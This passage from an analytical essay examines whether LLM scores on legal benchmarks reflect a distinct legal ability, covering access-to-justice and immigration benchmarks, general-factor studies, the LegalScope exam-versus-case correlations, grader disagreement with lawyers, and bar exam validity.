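Scores are much less even on tests of legal help for the public than on *LegalBench*. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures built the Access to Justice Benchmark to find out how well AI can guide someone who has a legal problem and no lawyer. Sacra's company profile *Vals AI* lists NextLadder Ventures among the investors in Vals AI's August 2026 funding round.

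EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes the results of 23 models on a legal benchmark. Legal aid experts helped write scenarios under the laws of six American states. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the models could ask questions and search the web. An automated grader checked each conversation against a rubric. Models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% of those for identifying a specific service, such as a local legal aid group.

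Most of the models pointed people to national directories. The tenant would get a long list of organizations with no indication of which one takes housing cases in her county. Knowing where to send a client is part of a competent general practitioner's job, so this failure bears on legal ability, even if it may seem more like a lack of local knowledge. The models also had access to the web and could have looked up local organizations. The top model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, met 76% of all criteria, below the 80% that Vals AI had set as the threshold for a dependable first contact.

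Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* has 262 questions about American immigration law, which experts wrote from the point of view of seven kinds of user. In the results of October 28, 2026, the best of 25 models, Claude Fable 5.1, met 75.4% of the criteria on average and answered 26.3% of the questions completely correctly. Every model was better at explaining the general rules than at applying them to the user's situation. Models that asked more questions earned credit for fact-finding but did not give better advice.

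The models met 64.0% of the criteria on established law and 7.3% of those on rules from 2025 and 2026. A low score on recent rules is unsurprising for a model that relies on memory. More strikingly, the models tended to miss the same criteria. If each had an independent 7.3% chance of meeting any given criterion, the 25 models between them would have met about 85% of the criteria on recent rules, but they met about 29%. A user who asks several models for a second opinion will often find the same information missing from each answer. Web search helped, but even the best model with search met only 43.1% of the criteria on recent rules.

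Both benchmarks grade models against criteria written by experts, and neither leaderboard includes scores for lawyers. A good immigration lawyer might also miss an item that another expert considered essential, so a rate of 26.3% completely correct answers is hard to interpret without a lawyers' rate for comparison. The differences between kinds of task are more informative than the totals, although some criteria may be harder than others for anyone. New tests are starting to cover the same weak points in other legal systems. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes one with 1,860 scenarios in ten areas of Singapore law, which tests whether models notice that a fact is missing.

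The broad claim is well supported for a large group of tasks that involve explaining settled law and answering short questions about it. Models do this well in contract law, across most of *LegalBench*, and for ordinary civil problems in six states. The evidence is much weaker for applying the law to a particular person, handling rules that have just changed, and finding local help. These tasks come up in nearly every area of law, from housing to tax, so adding more subjects to a set of short questions would make it look broader but still leave these tasks untested.

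## Correlations across tests and the general factor

The unified claim, that one law-specific ability explains models' scores, needs evidence that scores on different legal tests correlate more strongly than general ability alone would make them. Researchers have found strong correlations among LLMs' scores on tests of mathematics, programming, science and reading, but their analyses include very little law.

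### Extracting a factor, step by step

The starting point is a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. From any two columns a researcher can calculate a correlation, which is 1 if the scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no such relationship. Suppose thirty invented models take three legal tests, with these correlations:

| | Issue-spotting | Interpretation | Drafting |
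|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Interpretation | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Drafting | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1 |

The researcher then puts the three sets of scores on a common scale and looks for the weighted total that captures as much of the variation between models as one number can. Statisticians call this total the first principal component. A test's loading is its correlation with the total. Here the loadings are 0.936 for issue-spotting, 0.897 for interpretation and 0.850 for drafting. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance in that test that the component accounts for, and averaging the squares gives the share for the whole set:

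$$\frac{0.936^2+0.897^2+0.850^2}{3}\approx0.80$$

One number therefore accounts for 80% of the variance. Even three unrelated tests would give 33%, because the component could equal the score on one of them.

Factor analysis is closely related to this method, but it models only the variation that the tests share and treats the rest as noise or as specific to one test. If there is a single factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.966, 0.828 and 0.725 reproduce all three correlations in the table (0.966 × 0.828 is 0.80, for example), and this factor accounts for 71% of the variance. The same data can give 80% or 71% depending on the method, so modest differences between studies that used different methods mean little.

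A high percentage also doesn't show that one factor is enough. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, analyzed the scores of 3,792 models on six benchmarks from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. Every benchmark had a loading of at least 0.65 on a general factor, yet a statistical model with only that factor fitted the data poorly. MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GSM8K, a school mathematics test, still had a correlation of 0.40 in the variation that the general factor didn't explain. Federiakin attributes this to the mathematical questions in MMLU. If there is a distinct legal ability, it should likewise appear as a correlation between legal tests that remains after accounting for the general factor.

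### A single cause or many small ones

Spearman, who first proposed a general factor in people, thought of it as a kind of mental energy. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson soon suggested instead that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

To illustrate Thomson's idea, suppose legal work involves 100 small skills, such as counting days, noticing the word "unless" and remembering who signed what. The skills are independent of each other and equally important. Two tests that each use 80 of them, and have 64 in common, will correlate at 64/80, or 0.80. If many tests overlap this much, they will produce a strong general factor, even though no single ability lies behind it.

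Thomson accepted a limited form of the statistical pattern, as Krakauer notes, but denied that a single capacity causes it. Other psychologists have suggested that abilities become correlated because they help each other develop, which also requires no single capacity.

With LLMs, the common cause may also lie outside the model. A developer with more money can buy more computing power, collect more text and hire more people to write training examples. All 100 small skills may then improve together even if none helps with the others. A factor analysis of the finished models would show a strong general factor in this case, as it would if the models had one underlying ability to reason.

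If a single ability explains why scores on different legal tests correlate, high scores are a reason to expect success on untested legal work. If the scores instead reflect overlapping small skills, how well they predict success on a new task depends on whether it uses the same skills. For example, getting a nervous client to say when she returned her keys may use very few of the skills that matter on a written exam.

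### The general factor in LLMs

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analyses the scores of 591 models on twelve tests of mathematics, common sense, reading and knowledge. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73. In people, the average across a wide range of mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. A group of mathematics questions had the highest loading on this factor.

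The comparison with people probably overstates somewhat how unified the models' abilities are. Ilić and Gignac point out that the LLM tests were often very long, which reduces random error and raises correlations, and that they covered a narrower range of abilities, with no spatial tests. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than the human figure.

They had also expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialized knowledge. That statistical model didn't work, and they found only one additional factor, which combined reading with knowledge. They leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning skill the language models acquired from training on similar material.

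A newer analysis found a similar result with harder tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) collected the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks, including graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, to 0.94 for the science benchmark GPQA.

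Krakauer found an even stronger pattern in a much smaller sample. Only 19 models had published scores on all five of the chosen benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, two levels of mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | Share of variance |
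|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is the basis for the title, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Krakauer suggests that developers built models in the same way until early 2024 and then began to specialize, for example by building models that reason at length before answering. If so, the general factor should weaken further as models become more different.

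The 64% figure is weak evidence, as Krakauer acknowledges, because it comes from only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the previous period to remove any real relationship between the tests, about one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of 64% or more. Chance would produce such figures more often with four models.

The earlier part of the decline is a little better supported. On the five-benchmark set, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. Krakauer regards this as real divergence between models. But average scores rose from 59% to 80% over the same time, and tests become worse at separating models as scores approach the maximum, so correlations can fall even if the models have not specialized.

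Krakauer finds further signs of specialization after removing the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as trade-offs between abilities. Most of this negative correlation may be an artifact of the arithmetic. When five tests have nearly equal loadings, removing the component is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. A model that is above its average on one test must then be below it on another, so the correlations will average about −0.25 regardless of the models' abilities. The same problem would affect a study that extracted a general factor from a set of legal tests and examined the remaining correlations. Those correlations would show which legal tests resemble each other, but not whether law is distinct from anything else.

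### Whether the factor is an artifact

LLMs are not independent of each other the way people in a psychology study are. Many are modified versions of the same base model, so 591 models derived from a dozen originals may provide little more information than the dozen would. Most developers also train on overlapping collections of web text, but shared text does not by itself create correlations between test scores, because those come from differences between models.

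Ilić and Gignac tried to avoid counting copies of the same model by discarding near-duplicates. They started with 3,862 models and removed those with very similar results or with similar names and the same size. Larger, less strictly filtered samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave much the same results. This is a good answer to the objection about copies, but a weaker one to the objection about shared lineage, because two developers can adapt the same base model and give their versions completely different names.

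The correlations could also reflect progress over time. Later models do better than earlier ones on everything, so any two tests will correlate across a sample that spans several years, just as height and vocabulary would among children aged four to fourteen. Krakauer therefore estimated how much each benchmark's scores rose with release date and analyzed only how far each model was above or below the trend. All ten correlations were still positive, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time inflates the general factor but does not account for most of it.

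Model size is harder to deal with. Kearns analyzed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language problems, and concluded that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. The dominant factor tended to rise with the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but size accounted for slightly less than half of its variation. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

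Kearns also reports that the single dominant factor breaks up in a statistical model that includes size, but the split seems to come from a rescaling of the scores in the same analysis. The rescaling allows for slower progress near the top and bottom of a test's range. In the ordinary analysis, the dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. With the rescaling but without size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. With both, the figures were almost the same, at 41%, 36% and 14%.

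Even if differences in size explain the general factor, the factor may still reflect general ability, because larger models can learn more from the same text. In that case, removing the effect of size would remove part of the ability too, just as removing the effect of years of schooling would remove part of what children know. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and general ability, with the largest gains among small models.

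Developers also know which benchmarks people watch and can train models to do well on them. If some companies prepared their models for all the popular tests and others didn't, the prepared models would score higher on all of them, producing a general factor that reflected test preparation. One way to check for this is to see whether the correlation extends to tests that developers are less likely to have prepared for. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three adapted neuropsychological tests, which involved completing patterns, searching boxes for tokens and working out a hidden rule for sorting cards. The models' combined scores correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. Ten models is a small sample, but preparation for particular benchmarks can't easily explain a correlation that high.

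The pattern therefore looks real, at least for models up to 2025. Its cause is still unknown, because none of these checks can distinguish one underlying ability from many small skills that improve together.

### Why a general factor does not reveal a legal one

If scores on tests of mathematics, medicine and history share a general factor, scores on two legal tests will probably correlate as well, so their correlation is weak evidence of an ability specific to law.

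Ilić and Gignac's data include a little law, in a group of questions on international law, business ethics and philosophy. Models' scores on this group correlated at 0.98 with their scores on medical and health questions. The two groups ranked models almost identically, so scores on the first may not reflect legal and ethical knowledge in particular.

The ten benchmarks behind the 75% figure include no dedicated legal test. The closest is MMLU-Pro, in which law is one of fourteen subjects. A factor can describe only the tests used to derive it, and standard benchmarks can leave a lot out. Haznitrama and colleagues also found that models' scores on the picture version of the pattern-completion test had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on the standard benchmarks. Some legal tasks might be equally unrelated to the usual tests, and a factor analysis that excluded those tasks would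 not show this.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, included several legal tests in a much more varied set. They gave 44 tasks to 60 models and extracted eight factors. The legal tests did not form a group of their own:

| Legal test | Loading | Non-legal tests on the same factor |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing inferences from contracts | 0.78 | Recognizing paraphrases, judging the tone of film reviews |
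| *LegalBench* | 0.50 | Medical exam questions, elementary science |
| Choosing supporting legal authority | 0.40 | Graduate-level science |

Each legal test thus shared a factor with non-legal tests that seem to make similar demands. This would be expected if legal work draws on several general skills, and it is evidence against a single law-specific ability. The evidence is limited because three legal tests give a legal factor little chance to appear. Maimon and colleagues also used a method that keeps the factors uncorrelated, which tends to spread any general ability across all of them. Their eight factors are therefore compatible with the single strong factor in the other studies.

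### Taking general ability out of a legal correlation

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two sets of scores would be related among models that were equal on a third. For two legal tests A and B and a non-legal test C, the formula is

$$r_{AB\cdot C}=\frac{r_{AB}-r_{AC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}$$

Suppose the two legal tests are on contracts and criminal procedure, and they correlate at 0.80. If each also correlates at 0.85 with a science test, the partial correlation between the legal tests is (0.80 − 0.7225) / (1 − 0.7225), or about 0.28, so the science test also measures most of what the legal tests have in common. If each correlates at only 0.50 with the science test, the partial correlation is 0.55 / 0.75, or about 0.73. The legal tests correlate at 0.80 in both cases, so we can't tell from that correlation alone which case is true.

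Even a correlation of 0.73 would not prove a legal ability. The two legal tests might both use long passages, come from the same exam board, or have questions that leaked into the same models' training data. Any of these would leave the legal scores correlated even after controlling for science test scores.

The science test might also be a poor measure of general ability. A short test with a lot of random error in its scores would correlate weakly with everything. If about two-thirds of the variation in scores were random error, a true correlation of 0.85 would appear as 0.50. The two cases above could therefore describe the same models, measured with a good science test in one case and a bad one in the other. Researchers can reduce this problem by replacing the single science test with a general factor from many non-legal tests. They have to keep legal content out of those tests, or they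 will remove the legal ability they are looking for.

When tests correlate very highly, small errors in measuring those correlations can also change the partial correlation greatly. In the LexGenius scores, legal understanding and legal ethics correlated at about 0.96 across twelve models. If each also correlated at 0.95 with a good general test, their partial correlation controlling for that test would be 0.59. If each correlated with it at 0.97 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.32. Twelve models are too few to measure a correlation that precisely, or to distinguish either partial correlation reliably from zero.

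Small samples can also make related skills look unrelated. Alsagheer and colleagues (2025) compared six models' performance on bar exam questions and reasoning puzzles. With so few models, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.8, so a weak correlation would not show that reasoning skill has little to do with legal skill. Neither would a gap between the average scores, since the puzzles might be harder or the models might have seen more bar questions in training. The study is now mainly of historical interest. Even with many more models, it could not have established limited transfer, because it compared finished models and did not test whether training on one task improves performance on the other.

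None of the analyses of LLMs described here used only legal tasks, and none was designed to test for a legal factor. Such a test would need several kinds of legal task, such as choosing an answer, writing an opinion and drafting a clause, along with non-legal tasks in the same formats. A legal opinion could be matched with a medical report, for example. The statistical model would include a general factor for all the tasks and a legal factor for the legal ones only. The test would also need many language models with different origins. Just distinguishing a partial correlation of 0.28 from zero takes about fifty independent models, and far fewer than fifty developers train large models from scratch.

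Alexander and Sherwin hold that lawyers reason as everyone else does, and a negligible legal factor would fit that view. A substantial one would fit better with Schauer and Spellman's view that legal training develops a skill of its own, although shared legal knowledge could also produce such a factor.

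## Whether exam scores predict performance on real cases

Scores on different legal tests can rise together without showing how well a model would handle an actual dispute. The most direct way to check whether exam scores predict this is to give the same models both exam questions and real cases, as *LegalScope* did.

### Exam questions and court judgments

The exam part of the benchmark has 861 questions, of which 603 come from the United States, 94 from China, 86 from the United Kingdom and 78 from Australia. Most come from bar exams or similar tests. Some questions keep their original answer choices, but the model must also explain its choice. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 4 by comparing it with a reference answer.

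The case part comes from 56 Chinese judgments with names and other identifying details removed. The researchers divided the judgments into 138 legal issues and wrote two prompts for each, 276 in total. One prompt asks the model to defend the court's treatment of the issue and the other asks it to attack that treatment, which makes it harder to succeed by guessing who won. For example, if a court had ruled that the landlord's list was late, one prompt would ask for an argument supporting the ruling. A good model might answer the other by arguing that the thirty days ran from the end of the lease.

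The model has to write two paragraphs without searching for sources or adding facts. The prompt hides the laws the court relied on, so the model must choose its own. Practicing lawyers reviewed the case materials, and the grader gives each answer 0 to 4 points on three criteria:

- Citation relevance is whether the cited law bears on the issue and the answer explains what it is cited for.
- Constraint extraction is whether the answer keeps to the assigned side, the given facts and the requested format.
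- Argument validity is whether the conclusion follows from the law and the facts.

The case score is the average of the three, and *LegalScope* converts all scores to a scale from 0 to 100.

The cases are real, but someone has already summarized the facts and stated the issue. In the deposit dispute, the model would start after the lawyer had interviewed the tenant and worked out what the case was about. The prompts therefore test more of a lawyer's work than a bar question does, but much less than a client's file would.

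### A strong association with large exceptions

*LegalScope* tested 28 "model groups", some of which are the same model at different reasoning settings. The average score was 72.6 on the exam part and 73.0 on the case part. An earlier, stricter version of the case rubric gave an average of only 58.0, so the similar scores do not show that the cases were as hard as the exams.

Exam and case scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.817, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.93. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was 0.708. *LegalScope* calls this association "transfer", but nobody trained a model on exam questions to see whether its case work improved. The result shows only that models that do well on exams tend to do well on cases, and both could depend on the size of the model.

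The correlation depends heavily on one model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that scored 45.6 on the exams and 31.6 on the cases, far below nearly all the others. Without it, the published scores have a correlation of about 0.72. Among the 14 models with the highest exam scores, the correlation is only about 0.25, and with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. A law firm would normally choose among models in that top half. The exam clearly separates weak models from strong ones, but there is little evidence that it can rank the strong ones.

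Comparisons between related models also show that exam gains did not always carry over to cases:

| Comparison | Difference on exams | Difference on cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high over medium reasoning | +8.3 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 over DeepSeek V3.2 | +5.7 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) over GPT-5.4 Mini | +2.4 | +9.9 |
| Grok 4.5 over Grok 4.3 | 0.0 | +10.2 |

GPT-5.5 already scored 91.0 on the cases with medium reasoning, so it had little room to improve. The Grok models are a better example of what an exam can miss. The newer model did far better on cases than Grok 4.3, but someone who looked only at the exam scores would see no reason to upgrade.

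The grader's notes on the case answers revealed five recurring failures. The right-hand column gives invented examples from the deposit dispute:

| Failure | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Citing law that does not fit | The letter relies on a deposit statute that the legislature has repealed |
| Leaving out a condition | It says the list was late without establishing when the tenant returned the keys |
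| Adding facts | It mentions a dated photograph that is not in the file |
| Drifting from the assigned side | It begins by arguing for the tenant and ends by agreeing with the landlord |
| Jumping to a conclusion | It states the rule on ordinary wear and declares victory without discussing the carpet |

One of the real cases concerned whether a court should allow a second expert appraisal in a medical malpractice dispute. Qwen3 235B defended the court's refusal and wrote that the first appraisers had reviewed all the outpatient records and electrocardiograms. The prompt contained no such information, though a lawyer who skimmed the answer might well have found it convincing. The answer scored 4 points for its citations and 3 for its argument, but only 1 for keeping to the constraints.

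### Whether the association is specific to law

If the legal exam predicts case scores only because it measures general ability, a good exam in other subjects should predict them about as well. *LegalScope* tried this with C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions in many subjects. It could match 14 of its models to published C-Eval scores, and it compared both tests with scores on a separate set of case results:

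| Test | Pearson correlation with case scores | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation without LLaMA 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 0.808 | 0.074 | −0.522 |
| Chinese legal exam | 0.831 | 0.558 | 0.616 |

The two tests look equally good in the first column, but only the legal exam's association remains without LLaMA. C-Eval's 0.808 depends entirely on LLaMA, which scores far below the other thirteen models on both C-Eval and the real cases. That one outlier produces a high Pearson correlation, even though among the other thirteen models, performance on real cases tends to fall as C-Eval scores rise.

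The unified claim predicts this kind of result. The contrast is also somewhat surprising, because exams usually rank models similarly. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) found that rankings on C-Eval's individual subject groups were very close to the overall C-Eval ranking.

However, thirteen models is a very small sample. If the models were independent of each other, the 95% interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.87 for the legal exam's correlation of 0.616, and from about −0.83 to 0.04 for C-Eval's −0.522. These intervals don't overlap, so chance alone doesn't easily explain the gap between the two tests. But several of the models come from the same developers, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

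The negative figure is also hard to take at face value, because it would mean that models with more general knowledge are worse at legal cases. More likely, C-Eval was a poor measure of general ability for these models. It dates from 2023, so recent models may all score near the top, and the published scores may come from slightly different versions of the models. *LegalScope* also made a second comparison, in which it matched ten models to nearby versions. There, the legal exam correlated with case scores at 0.873, C-Eval at −0.331 and CMMLU, another general Chinese test, at −0.327. This is weak confirmation because the matching is even looser. *LegalScope* treats both comparisons as exploratory.

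The legal exam also had an advantage unrelated to law, because *LegalScope* used the same LLM to grade written answers to both the exam questions and the case prompts. A model whose prose appealed to that grader would have scored higher on both. A partial correlation would be worth calculating only with many more models and a non-legal exam that also had written answers graded by the same LLM.

The American questions predicted performance on Chinese cases about as well as the Chinese questions did, with a correlation of 0.820 for the American questions and 0.788 for the Chinese ones. Matching the subject did not help either. Across 20 model configurations, the correlation between tort questions and tort cases was 0.807. The ability that the exams and cases both test therefore seems to be mostly something other than knowledge of Chinese law or of a particular subject. It could be a skill in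 legal reasoning that works across borders, or a general ability to read carefully and write a clear argument about anything.

### When lawyers grade the same answers

Human reviewers graded the models' answers to 80 of the exam questions, and their scores had a correlation of 0.910 with the automatic ones. Two practicing Chinese lawyers graded the answers to ten of the case prompts, 280 answers in all. The correlation between the lawyers' average score and the automatic score for these answers was only 0.312.

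Part of the difference arises because an exam answer can be compared with a reference answer, while a case argument can be good in several ways. Case answers also received similar scores, with about 70% of the automatic marks being 3 or 4, and correlations tend to be lower when scores vary little.

But the lawyers agreed with each other reasonably well. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was between 0.56 and 0.68 for the three criteria. The automatic grader was also fairly consistent when it scored 200 answers five times, so it seems to have applied a different standard from the lawyers'. The average scores for the 280 answers would not have revealed this, because they were 71.7 from the grader and about 74 from the lawyers.

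The grader was a version of GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models tested. It ranked GPT-5.5 with high reasoning first on the cases, while the lawyers ranked that model ninth on their ten prompts. On the same answers, the grader scored GPT-5.4 Mini above Gemini 3 Flash (91.7 to 70.8), while the lawyers scored it lower (76.7 to 82.5). The grader was not shown which model had written each answer, but it may have given higher scores to answers in a style like its own.

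Three versions of Google's Gemini Flash are among the exceptions, but their drop from about 85 on the exams to 73 or 74 on the cases may be mostly a fault of the grader. The lawyers ranked these models second, third and fourth, although ten prompts are too few to be sure.

With human grades for both parts, the overall correlation between the 28 models' published exam and case scores is about 0.70, or 0.56 without LLaMA, so the association can't be due only to how GPT-5.5 grades. *LegalScope* has released its case prompts and all 7,728 case answers with their scores, so outsiders can investigate further, though it has withheld most of the exam questions for copyright reasons.

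Exams can have the same grading problem when they require explanations. In *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025), patent professionals graded models' answers to a patent attorney exam without knowing which model had written them. Their grades and the automatic measures differed on which years' exams the models had handled well. The professionals found serious flaws in the reasons these now outdated models gave, even where the true-or-false answers may have improved.

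### Bar exam scores and lawyers' work

Whether exam scores predict professional performance is also an open question for people. Answering it requires a measure of how good a lawyer is. Shultz and Zedeck (2023) explain how they developed one in *Lawyer Effectiveness Before, During and After Law School*. They interviewed lawyers, law students, professors, judges and clients about what makes a lawyer effective. More than 2,000 people took part across the project's phases. They listed 26 factors in eight categories, with over 700 examples of good and bad performance. The factors include legal analysis and research, but also negotiation, planning, dealing with clients, working with others and character.

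Written exams leave out much of this list. *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness* (Shultz and Zedeck, 2011) covered over 3,000 graduates of two California law schools. The grades and test scores that American law schools use to select students predicted first-year law school grades but mostly did not predict professional competence. Tests of personality, interests, values and judgment did predict it.

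A study in Nevada then tested whether bar exam scores predict how well lawyers perform. It began as an argument between David Faigman, a law school dean who had criticized the exam, and Richard Trachok, who chaired the state's bar examiners and defended it. The two worked on the study with Jason Scott and others. Faigman and Trachok report in Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023) that 37% of the state's 1,414 lawyers with one to five years of experience took part. According to AccessLex's *Raising the Bar* (2023), these 524 lawyers rated themselves and named supervisors, colleagues and judges who could rate them too. The survey covered five abilities based on Shultz and Zedeck's factors, including legal reasoning, finding the relevant facts and writing clearly.

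Scores on the multiple-choice part had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with these ratings, as did scores on the essays and on the performance test, in which candidates work from a file of facts and law. Only the judges' ratings showed a modest correlation with written scores. Faigman's university reports that nearly half of those who failed on their first attempt were rated at least as highly as those who passed (UC Law SF, 2025). If the exam had no connection with the ratings, about half of those who failed would be rated above the typical lawyer who passed.

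The result is striking because an exam should predict these five abilities well. The survey left out most of the personal skills on Shultz and Zedeck's list. But the survey has weaknesses that would make any correlation look smaller. Everyone in it had eventually been licensed, so the people with the lowest scores were missing. Participants also volunteered and chose their own raters, who probably rated them generously.

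Suppose bar scores correlate at 0.50 with true skill among everyone who takes the exam. If the scores of licensed lawyers are only 60% as spread out, the correlation among them falls to about 0.33. If half of the variation in the ratings also comes from differences between raters, it falls to about 0.23. That is still not negligible, so the narrower spread of scores and the differences between raters probably explain some of the Nevada result but not all of it.

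The exam may still be useful for excluding people who know almost no law, and the study's leaders accept that there is probably some score below which nobody should receive a license. Nevada has nevertheless changed its system. From February 2027, candidates will take a multiple-choice test of basic law and a practical test, and complete 60 hours of supervised practice.

### One case as a guide to the next

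Medicine has a longer record of testing whether a professional who handles one case well will handle the next one well. In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka observed physicians working through cases, expecting to find a general method that made some of them better. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes such studies, in which doctors and students thought aloud while examining people who acted as patients. Both groups formed a few possible diagnoses early on and then looked for evidence for or against them, but the doctors had better ideas about what the diagnosis might be. Success on one case did not predict success on another.

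Tests on paper gave a similar result. From the 1960s, medical schools used written simulations of patients, in which a student had to choose each question, examination and treatment. *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* (Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2019) reports that students' scores on one patient correlated only about 0.1 to 0.2 with their scores on another. Experts also disagreed about the best way to work through a case. *Clinical Reasoning* notes that performance is inconsistent even between patients with the same diagnosis. Researchers call this case specificity or content specificity. Many had hoped to find a general skill at solving clinical problems. According to *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, the medical educator Christine McGuire dismissed that skill as a "chimera" in 1985.

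If law is similar, a lawyer's success in one tenant's deposit dispute does little to predict how well she will handle the next tenant's case, let alone a tax appeal. That would fit Schauer and Spellman's view that expertise comes from experience with particular kinds of case.

At first sight, models look very different from doctors, since their exam and case scores have a correlation of 0.817. But that figure compares averages over hundreds of questions, while the medical figures compare single cases. Averaging removes much of the luck involved in any one case. If two single cases typically have a correlation of *r*, the averages of two sets of *n* such cases should have a correlation of

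$$R=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If the correlation *r* between doctors' scores on two single cases is 0.15, their scores on two sets of ten cases would correlate at about 0.64, and on two sets of fifty at about 0.90. So a low correlation between single cases is compatible with a stable difference between good and bad doctors, which shows only over many patients. To reach a correlation of 0.80, a test would need about 23 cases if *r* is 0.15, and 36 if it is 0.10.

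So the 0.817 doesn't show whether models are more consistent from case to case than doctors are. Someone could calculate that from the released answers by checking how well each model's score on one judgment predicts its score on another. Until then, it would be safer to assume that a model has to be tested on at least as many cases as a medical student. On that assumption, the ten prompts that the lawyers graded would be too few to rank the models reliably, even if the lawyers had agreed perfectly.

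### What an exam implies about a person and a model

Exam scores predict performance much better in *LegalScope* than in Nevada, but this doesn't show that exams are a better guide to models than to lawyers. The main reason is that the 28 models differ enormously in ability, while the Nevada lawyers had all finished their training and obtained a license. Among the models with the best exam scores, the correlation falls to 0.25, which is much closer to what one might find among lawyers. The outcomes also differ, since *LegalScope* uses another written answer to a given set of facts, while the Nevada raters judged a person's work over months or years.

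*Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) warns that a model that passes a professional exam does not generally have the abilities of the people who pass it. The Nevada result strengthens this warning. If scores hardly distinguish better from worse lawyers, a client's confidence in a licensed lawyer has to rest largely on other things, such as her training and the fact that she could lose her license. A model does not get these by earning the same score.

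Models can also make errors that bar examiners have little reason to test for, because few law graduates would make them. For example, a model might describe an electrocardiogram review that appears nowhere in the file. A model's exam score would be more informative if the exam also tested for such errors, as the case prompts in *LegalScope* do.

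## Experiments on transfer between legal tasks

The "transfer" in *LegalScope* is only an association between exam and case scores. To find out whether learning one task improves performance on another, researchers have to change what a model learns. Comparing finished models can't show this, because a bigger training budget may improve a model at both contracts and torts (wrongs such as negligence) even if neither subject helps with the other.

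In a transfer experiment, researchers train a copy of a model on some legal subtasks and compare it with the original on other subtasks. The two were identical before the training, so the training must have caused any difference too large to be chance, but the difference alone doesn't show what the copy learned.

### What each design rules out

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 deposit disputes and it gets better at them. It may have learned to apply a rule to facts, but it may also have memorized the thirty-day deadline or learned to end its answers with a single letter. Researchers have four main ways to separate these possibilities:

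| Design | Example | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Train on some legal subtasks and test on others | Train on deposits, test on wills | The model has only practiced the tested subtask |
| Change the jurisdiction | Train on Chinese leases, test on American ones | The model has only learned one country's rules |
| Supply invented or altered law | Put a new deadline in the statute | The model remembers the rule from its training |
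| Keep the doctrine and change the format | Ask for a letter instead of a choice among four options | The model has only learned to handle one type of question |

Altering the law makes for a particularly strict test because the right answer conflicts with what the model may have learned in training. In the deposit dispute, the landlord sent the list after thirty-nine days, missing the statute's thirty-day deadline. If the testers change the deadline to forty-five days in the statute they supply, the list is on time. A model that still calls it late is not applying the supplied statute.

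None of these designs rules out improvement that isn't specific to law. A model that became a more careful reader during training would do better on wills, American leases, altered statutes and letters, and also on questions about medicine.

### Twelve points on contracts, five on torts

Suppose a model trains on contract tasks and then gains 12 percentage points on contracts, 5 on torts and 4 on medical questions. Only about 1 point of the gain on torts seems to be transfer specific to law, because the model gained nearly as much on the medical questions, which have no legal content.

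Even the 1-point difference is uncertain. If each test has 1,000 questions, and training changes a fifth of the model's answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points either way. The subtraction also assumes that a general improvement would raise both scores equally, which may be false if the medical questions are much harder.

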